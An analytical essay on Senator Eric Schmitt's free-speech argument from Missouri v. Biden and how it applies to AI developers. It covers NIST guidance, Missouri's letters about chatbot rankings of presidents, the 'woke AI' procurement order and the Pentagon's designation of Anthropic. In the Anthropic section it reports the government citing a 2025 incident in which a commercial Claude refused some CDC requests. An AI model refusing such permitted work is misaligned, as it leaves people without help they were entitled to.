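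Eugene Volokh's warning that a regulated company may hear a polite request as an order could apply to a voluntary standard if the AI developer sells to the government or expects Congress to regulate it. Officials also used the word "misinformation" when they pressed platforms about COVID-19 posts, some of which were lawful opinion. But Schmitt's complaint about secrecy does not apply here, because NIST publishes its guidance and takes public comments on drafts. A company can also address the risk without silencing anyone, for instance by making it harder to mass-produce fake news sites.

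Two months later, the Trump administration adopted a similar objection in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST has been slow to do so. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of NIST slides from March, still listed the revision among the agency's assignments, and in August 2026 NIST's website described a new version as in progress. The slides also list an instruction to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", so the plan still has NIST judging the content of models' output.

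Altman gave the most direct answer to Schmitt's question. He agreed that jailing people for online posts was un-American, but he said that AI was "quite different than social media" because people use it one to one, and that it was "a little bit dangerous" to discuss the two in the same way. OpenAI's view was that adults should have a lot of freedom to use AI, within very wide limits. Altman has a commercial interest in light regulation, but his distinction matters for Schmitt's argument. A platform that removes a post under official pressure silences a particular person, who may notice and sue, while a developer can change a chatbot's answer without removing any user's post.

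Official pressure on a developer can still do harm despite that difference, which in one way makes matters worse. Altman told the same hearing that more than 500 million people a week used ChatGPT. If officials persuaded OpenAI to drop an argument from its answers, all of those people could be affected and few would be able to tell. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could at least identify the posts that had been removed, and they still struggled to prove who had caused the removal. Schmitt did not pursue the point. He said he was out of time and had many more questions.

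### Bias inside the model

Schmitt's fullest statement on AI and speech came on 10 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, testified about the AI Action Plan. According to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Schmitt began with "source bias", meaning that a language model reflects the slant of the material it draws on. He said this had been a serious problem with Google search results before the 2024 election and would remain one as people moved from search engines to chatbots. He objected particularly to Wikipedia, which he called "a hellscape of left-wing propaganda". He said that many popular models use Wikipedia to help decide which news outlets to trust, and that Wikipedia gives CNN and MSNBC its highest rating.

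He then read out six questions his staff had asked ChatGPT within the previous hour. It answered yes when asked whether children should receive gender-affirming care, whether such care was safe, whether children should be given LGBTQ books as part of their curriculum and whether masks were effective against COVID-19. It answered no when asked whether God was real and whether COVID-19 was made in a lab.

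This was a demonstration more than a test. Four of the six prompts demanded a yes or no, which stopped the model from giving reasons or the other side's case. Schmitt's staff tried one chatbot, apparently once per question, and he offered nothing to connect the answers to Wikipedia's ratings. The answers do show that a chatbot will take sides on a contested moral question when a user insists on one word, which is a reasonable worry when so many people rely on the same few models. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, who spoke next, had a less political explanation for bad answers. She said ChatGPT had got facts about her wrong, and that for her the question was "smart or dumb", not "woke or sleepy".

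The larger difficulty is that Schmitt did not say any official had caused these answers. Without official pressure, a developer that trains a slanted model is much like a platform that moderates on its own initiative, and the lawsuit's argument does not apply to it. Schmitt asked what the government thought of "disclosure requirements or audit standards or something". Disclosure might mean only telling users where a model's information comes from. An audit for bias would need someone to decide what an unbiased answer was, and if that person worked for the government, the arrangement would look much like the one Schmitt had sued to stop.

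Kratsios answered by pointing to federal purchasing. Trump had signed an executive order on "woke AI", and the White House budget office was writing guidance so that agencies would buy only models that were "truth seeking and accurate". Kratsios said most of the large developers were eager to sell to the government, so "we have a lot of leverage here". He described this as a way to "move the companies in a direction toward truth seeking and accurate models", not only to get better tools for federal workers, and later spoke of accurate models for the American people.

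Schmitt did not object to that, but suggested that bias was a reason to have as many competing developers as possible. Citing his role in filing *Missouri v. Biden*, he said one of his big concerns was that the Biden administration had been "trying to lock in monopolies in exchange for this kind of stuff". He said an open market would let people compare models and make up their own minds. Kratsios agreed, and said the previous administration had wanted a handful of developers that it could control through NIST's standards. He pointed to the Action Plan's support for open-source models.

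Competition is the part of Schmitt's answer that best fits his principle, because it doesn't require an official to decide which answers are true. The history he gave to support it is weaker, because the Missouri plaintiffs had complained that officials threatened big platforms with tougher antitrust law, which is nearly the opposite of offering them monopolies. A government could do both, but neither man gave an example at the hearing of such a bargain with an AI company.

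### How allies extended the argument

Other Republicans have made a more developed case that the government was trying to control AI models themselves. The House Judiciary Committee's staff made this case in a second report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, in December 2024. Hageman (2026), in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, quotes the report's main charge that the Biden administration had pressed companies to "advance equity" and to reduce "harmful and biased outputs", and that the companies "raced to comply", even letting the government inspect models before release. If officials did use threats to change what models would say, the lawsuit's argument would apply to AI almost unchanged.

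Companies may have complied quickly because they wanted the testing anyway, though, so their compliance does not prove a threat. In May 2025, with Trump back in office, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Altman about voluntary evaluations by independent experts. Altman told the Senate that outside testers were a "critical part" of OpenAI's process and found problems its own staff missed.

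In October 2025, Schmitt entered into the record a written statement in which Cruz took up the House argument. Cruz wrote in the statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's release *Sen. Cruz*, that the Biden administration had "volun-told" developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and harmful speech. He also mentioned the NSF grants and claimed that laws in California, Colorado and New York were continuing the effort to control what AI tells people. Entering a colleague's statement into the record is routine and does not show that Schmitt agrees with every line.

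The same statement announced the bill that became the JAWBONE Act. Hageman's House bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, followed in June 2026. Her July article describes the bill as a way to sue officials who use AI to violate speech rights, which differs from the description in her office's release.

Schmitt has made no known statement backing either bill, though both are close to his Censorship Accountability Act and he might be expected to support them. As a senator, he could not cosponsor Hageman's bill.

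### Safety rules, state laws and procurement

Cruz presents censorship as a reason to oppose AI safety rules and to have Washington override state AI laws, but Schmitt's questions at the September 2025 hearing do not show that he shares this reasoning. Cruz asked Kratsios about federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and attacked a Colorado law that he said would let state officials punish neutral computer code for offending "left wing politics". Schmitt questioned Kratsios a few minutes later and did not mention preemption or any state law.

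Schmitt's vote on preemption reveals little about his reasons. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's main budget bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, so Schmitt voted to remove it. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it, so the vote cannot be read as a vote against preemption in general. Later that year the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill. *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, which MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that had campaigned against the moratorium, describes the attempt. Schmitt has no known public statement on preemption, on grounds of censorship or any other, from that dispute or from 2026.

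Schmitt has said nearly as little about safety rules. His objection to NIST's guidance concerned one listed risk, and he has not said whether he also objects to guidance on cyberattacks or weapons. When he raised disclosure and audits with Kratsios, he mentioned a recent suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot. That suggests he is open to some requirements on developers for reasons unrelated to censorship.

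His most detailed AI proposal, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, doesn't rest on censorship either. He introduced it with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in December 2024 and again in the next Congress. It would cover AI and cloud computing companies that earn at least $50 million a year from the Defense Department. The department would have to award their contracts competitively, keep exclusive rights over government data, and reduce barriers to entry for smaller firms. It would also have to protect data it supplies for AI development from unauthorised use, and report every four years on market concentration in AI.

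In his office's press release *Senator Schmitt Renews Bipartisan Push to Support AI, Cloud Computing Innovation*, Schmitt says that relying on a few suppliers concentrates risk and stifles innovation. The release does not mention speech, bias or the lawsuit. So nine months before he offered Kratsios the remedy of a market with more AI companies, Schmitt had reached it by a different argument.

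## What critics dispute, and four cases that test the principle

Schmitt's opponents dispute both the facts of the original case and how he has used it since. The factual dispute is mostly about whether Facebook restricted posts because the White House wanted it to or would have restricted them anyway.

### What the White House emails prove

In *Murthy*, Justice Barrett wrote that much of Judge Doughty's evidence did not support his finding that officials and platforms had an "efficient report-and-censor relationship". Doughty had written, for instance, that a flood of White House demands for censorship led Twitter to create a faster channel for handling them. The email he cited was about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had pointed an official to a portal for reporting similar problems. Doughty had also counted demands by members of Congress, who were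 not defendants. He had stated that Facebook agreed to censor posts that broke none of its rules, when Facebook had explained that some posts qualified for milder measures but not for removal.

Those errors weaken the claim that a single coordinated system existed. They do less to weaken the evidence from the White House's own emails, on which Justice Alito based his dissent. He focused on one plaintiff, Jill Hines, and one platform, Facebook. He thought the officials' conduct was subtler than the New York regulator's in *Vullo* but "no less coercive". He argued that Facebook had good reason to keep the White House happy. It depended on Section 230, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had called antitrust lawsuits an "existential" threat, and it needed Washington's help with European regulators.

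Three exchanges from 2021 carry most of the weight, and they differ in what they show about cause.

In March, Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" about vaccine hesitancy, and a colleague warned that the White House was considering its options. Within about a week, Facebook told them that, besides removing false claims, it had been limiting the spread of "often-true content" that discouraged vaccination. That email counts against the view that the pressure concerned only falsehoods. But Facebook was describing something it already did, so the exchange is better evidence that it was placating an angry official than that it had imposed a new restriction.

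In April, Flaherty complained about a popular video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned the vaccines. Facebook replied that the video did not qualify for removal and left it up, though it reduced the video's reach. Flaherty responded with his remark about an insurrection. Facebook could evidently refuse the White House, but it is harder to tell whether the reduced reach was routine or a concession.

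The July exchange is the best evidence for Alito because Facebook changed its policies after a threat and then reported the changes to the government. On 16 July Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and four days later the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing Section 230. That same week Nick Clegg, a Facebook executive, wrote to the surgeon general to point out the policy changes the company had just made. Facebook had also removed 17 more pages, groups and accounts tied to the "disinformation dozen", twelve people whom a campaign group blamed for much of the anti-vaccine material online. But none of the plaintiffs was among the twelve.

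Alito filled that gap by reasoning that Facebook moderates posts by applying its policies, so if the White House got it to toughen a policy on subjects Hines posted about, the pressure affected how it treated her posts. Barrett wanted a closer match of official, platform, topic and date. Alito's approach better reflects how a large platform works, since a policy change can affect Hines even if nobody at the White House knows she exists. Barrett's approach avoids blaming the government for rules a company would have adopted on its own, and Facebook had been restricting Hines since 2020.

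Some evidence that surfaced after Doughty's ruling supports Alito's position. The House Judiciary Committee published a July 2021 exchange in which Clegg asked why Facebook had removed claims that the virus was man-made. A colleague answered, "Because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more." Facebook had begun removing that claim in February 2021, under tougher rules that, according to Barrett, it adopted before the White House started talking to the company. So either some pressure came earlier than the court record showed, or the "others" were mainly responsible. Zuckerberg told the committee in August 2024 that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff and that this was wrong, but also that the decision to remove posts had been Facebook's own, and each side has quoted the part that supports its case.

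### Whether the principle carries over to AI developers

An AI developer has one advantage over Hines. If an official forces OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI can sue over its own product and does not have to trace the harm through another company. It would have to persuade a court that the answers are its own expression, which *Moody* suggested but did not decide. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill also often choose not to sue.

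Four government actions are a fair test of the principle. The Trump administration took two of them, and Schmitt's successor as Missouri attorney general took one. The table compares all four on the same questions.

| Action | Did officials threaten a penalty? | Did they aim to change speech? | Did the law authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's voluntary AI guidance | No | In part, since it lists misinformation as a risk | Yes |
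| Missouri's letters on chatbot answers, 2025 | Yes, legal action under consumer law | Yes | It allows inquiries into deception, but not punishment of opinions |
| The "woke AI" order, 2025 | Only the loss of federal sales | Yes, in models the government buys | Probably, within federal purchasing |
| The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, openly | Mainly military use, though one court found punishment for criticism | Courts disagree |

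NIST's guidance is the weakest case of coercion, though it is the one Schmitt has criticised by name. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the agency to write a voluntary framework. The government's defence is that NIST did so publicly and left companies free to ignore the result. The commission in *Bantam Books* lost even though it called its notices advice, but it had police backing, and no enforcement body backs NIST. Senator Cruz's "volun-told" charge would change this assessment if some other agency had attached a consequence to refusing.

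### Missouri's letters about Trump

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, who had taken over *Missouri v. Biden* from Schmitt, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Donald Trump last. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey considered this contrary to "objective historical facts", such as Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. He demanded to know whether the companies had coached their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently and asked for all their internal records on how they select or censor what goes into the models.

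Bailey defended the letters as consumer protection. Missouri law lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices, and he argued that companies advertising neutral facts while slanting their answers might be breaking it. The argument is sound in general, since customers would have grounds to complain if a company promised neutrality and secretly tuned its chatbot against one politician. Bailey also presented the letters as a continuation of *Missouri v. Biden*, this time to stop AI from misleading the public.

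That comparison is very hard to defend. The lawsuit accused officials of using legal threats to change what private companies published, and Bailey, himself an official, made similar threats over what companies published. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that an attorney general may not use the power to enforce consumer law to change how a product ranks the president. She relied on *Vullo*, which fits closely because Bailey had real enforcement power over the companies he wrote to.

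The letters also raised the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor", an apparent reference to Section 230. In *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, Brown (2025) pointed out that this makes little sense, because Section 230's protection does not depend on whether a chatbot's text is neutral. She also thought "censorship" was an odd word for the chatbots' answers, since ranking Trump last does not stop him from saying anything.

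Missouri could argue that Bailey's inquiry was not a threat, since he asked for documents and did not explicitly ask for a different ranking. But he said the answers "may very well violate Missouri law" in the same release that complained of their treatment of "our President", and a company's lawyers could easily work out which answer would end the inquiry. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the purpose of such letters is often not to win in court, because embarrassing internal emails can be enough to force a change. She worried that companies would find it easier to appease an official than to fight one, even with the law on their side.

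Schmitt is not known to have commented on the letters. At a Senate hearing two months later, he read his own list of objectionable ChatGPT answers, but he did not threaten anyone with a penalty.

### "Woke AI" and the government as a customer

Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer has not deliberately built partisan judgments into the answers, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for the removal of its model.

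The administration defends the order by arguing that a customer may choose what it buys. The order cautions against regulating how models work in the private marketplace, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to everyone else. For federal purchases, this is a good argument, because an agency that wants a model to summarise tax rules without political commentary is not censoring the developer.

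The argument is weaker if the real purpose is to change the models everybody uses, and Michael Kratsios came close to saying that it is when he told Schmitt's hearing that federal purchasing gave the administration leverage over developers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions that define what its money pays for, but may not use that money to control speech outside the funded programme. That case involved grants, and a court might treat contracts differently. Still, it suggests asking whether a supplier can comply by making a separate version for the government. Anthropic has already made one for national security agencies, so this is possible, at least for a large developer.

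The neutrality standard is also a problem because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out and names no conservative counterpart. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, in Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem*, called neutrality an impossible but not unreasonable goal. In 2025 she had put more than 80 questions from two political quizzes to several leading models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most neutral, mainly because it kept refusing to give an opinion, while the answers of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shifted towards Musk's own views. Wirtschafter saw no effort by the Pentagon to push Grok towards neutrality. She acknowledged that such quizzes are a crude measure and that the industry has no agreed alternative, which is a reason to worry about officials deciding which models pass.

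Schmitt did not object when Kratsios described the order to him, and he has made no known statement on it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Anthropic dispute involves by far the heaviest penalty of the four cases, but it began over military use, not over what Claude tells the public. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides then argued their case in public and in private.

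The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

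That threat was explicit. Two federal courts have disagreed on the harder questions of whether the government was punishing speech and whether the law allowed the designation.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government argued that it was acting on a contract dispute, that no speech was at issue, and that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It said it could no longer trust the company not to tamper with a model whose workings are opaque. It also cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, a problem Anthropic then worked to fix.

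Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave the company security clearance and praised its work, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. In the memorandum justifying the designation, an official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, having no evidence that it could. Lin cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can attack speech by targeting a company's business relationships. When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment,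 the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result, ruling two to one for the Pentagon in a review of a parallel designation under a second law. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected the free speech claim, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The same court had declined to suspend the designation in April, in an order that traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

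Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The one before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The other applies to any person, including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress was worried about deceptive, subversive acts, and that a supplier commits none by openly enforcing its contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, but its worry is reasonable because the majority's reading means an ordinary licence restriction can make a supplier a security risk.

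Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

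The Anthropic dispute resembles *Missouri v. Biden* in the retaliation Lin found, in which the government used its power over a company's business to punish the company's own speech. But the officials in Schmitt's case wanted platforms to remove other people's posts, while Hegseth wanted to use a product without limits. The restrictions he objected to were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Schmitt's principle would not have applied if the Pentagon had simply bought from someone else. Kelly Sloan, a columnist with no sympathy for Amodei, made the same distinction in the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* (2026), writing that Anthropic may decline to sell and the Pentagon may find another vendor, but "that's not what happened".

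Schmitt has made no known public statement on the Anthropic dispute. His silence does not show which side he takes.

### Evidence that would settle the disputes

For Facebook, the most useful records would be internal messages written between an official's complaint and a policy change that show what the staff responsible thought they were responding to. Employees did discuss what prompted the change in the exchange about the man-made virus claim, but they were writing months later and named no official.

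AI models could provide better evidence, because developers keep dated versions of them and of the written instructions that shape their answers. Researchers could put Bailey's question about the presidents to versions from before and after July 2025, several hundred times each, since a chatbot may rank the presidents differently from one attempt to the next. A shift would not prove that Bailey caused it, because companies constantly change their models for other reasons. Proof would require an internal record tying the change to his letter. The charge that the Biden administration forced developers to alter their models needs the same kind of proof, a specific threat followed by a specific change.

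The case of the "woke AI" order depends on whether suppliers change only the models they sell to the government or also those they sell to everyone else. If only the federal versions change, the administration can say it is acting as a customer. That defence would be much weaker if suppliers changed both and their records showed that officials had asked them to. Records of which models agencies reject would show whether the neutrality test is politically neutral in practice.

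In Anthropic's case, the threat is already documented, but the government's motive is unresolved. A Pentagon risk assessment from before the argument became public would considerably strengthen the government's case, but Lin found none. The Pentagon's treatment of a supplier that refuses the same terms in private and never criticises the Pentagon would also be evidence. If that supplier only loses the contract, the government would struggle to argue that Anthropic's public statements made no difference.
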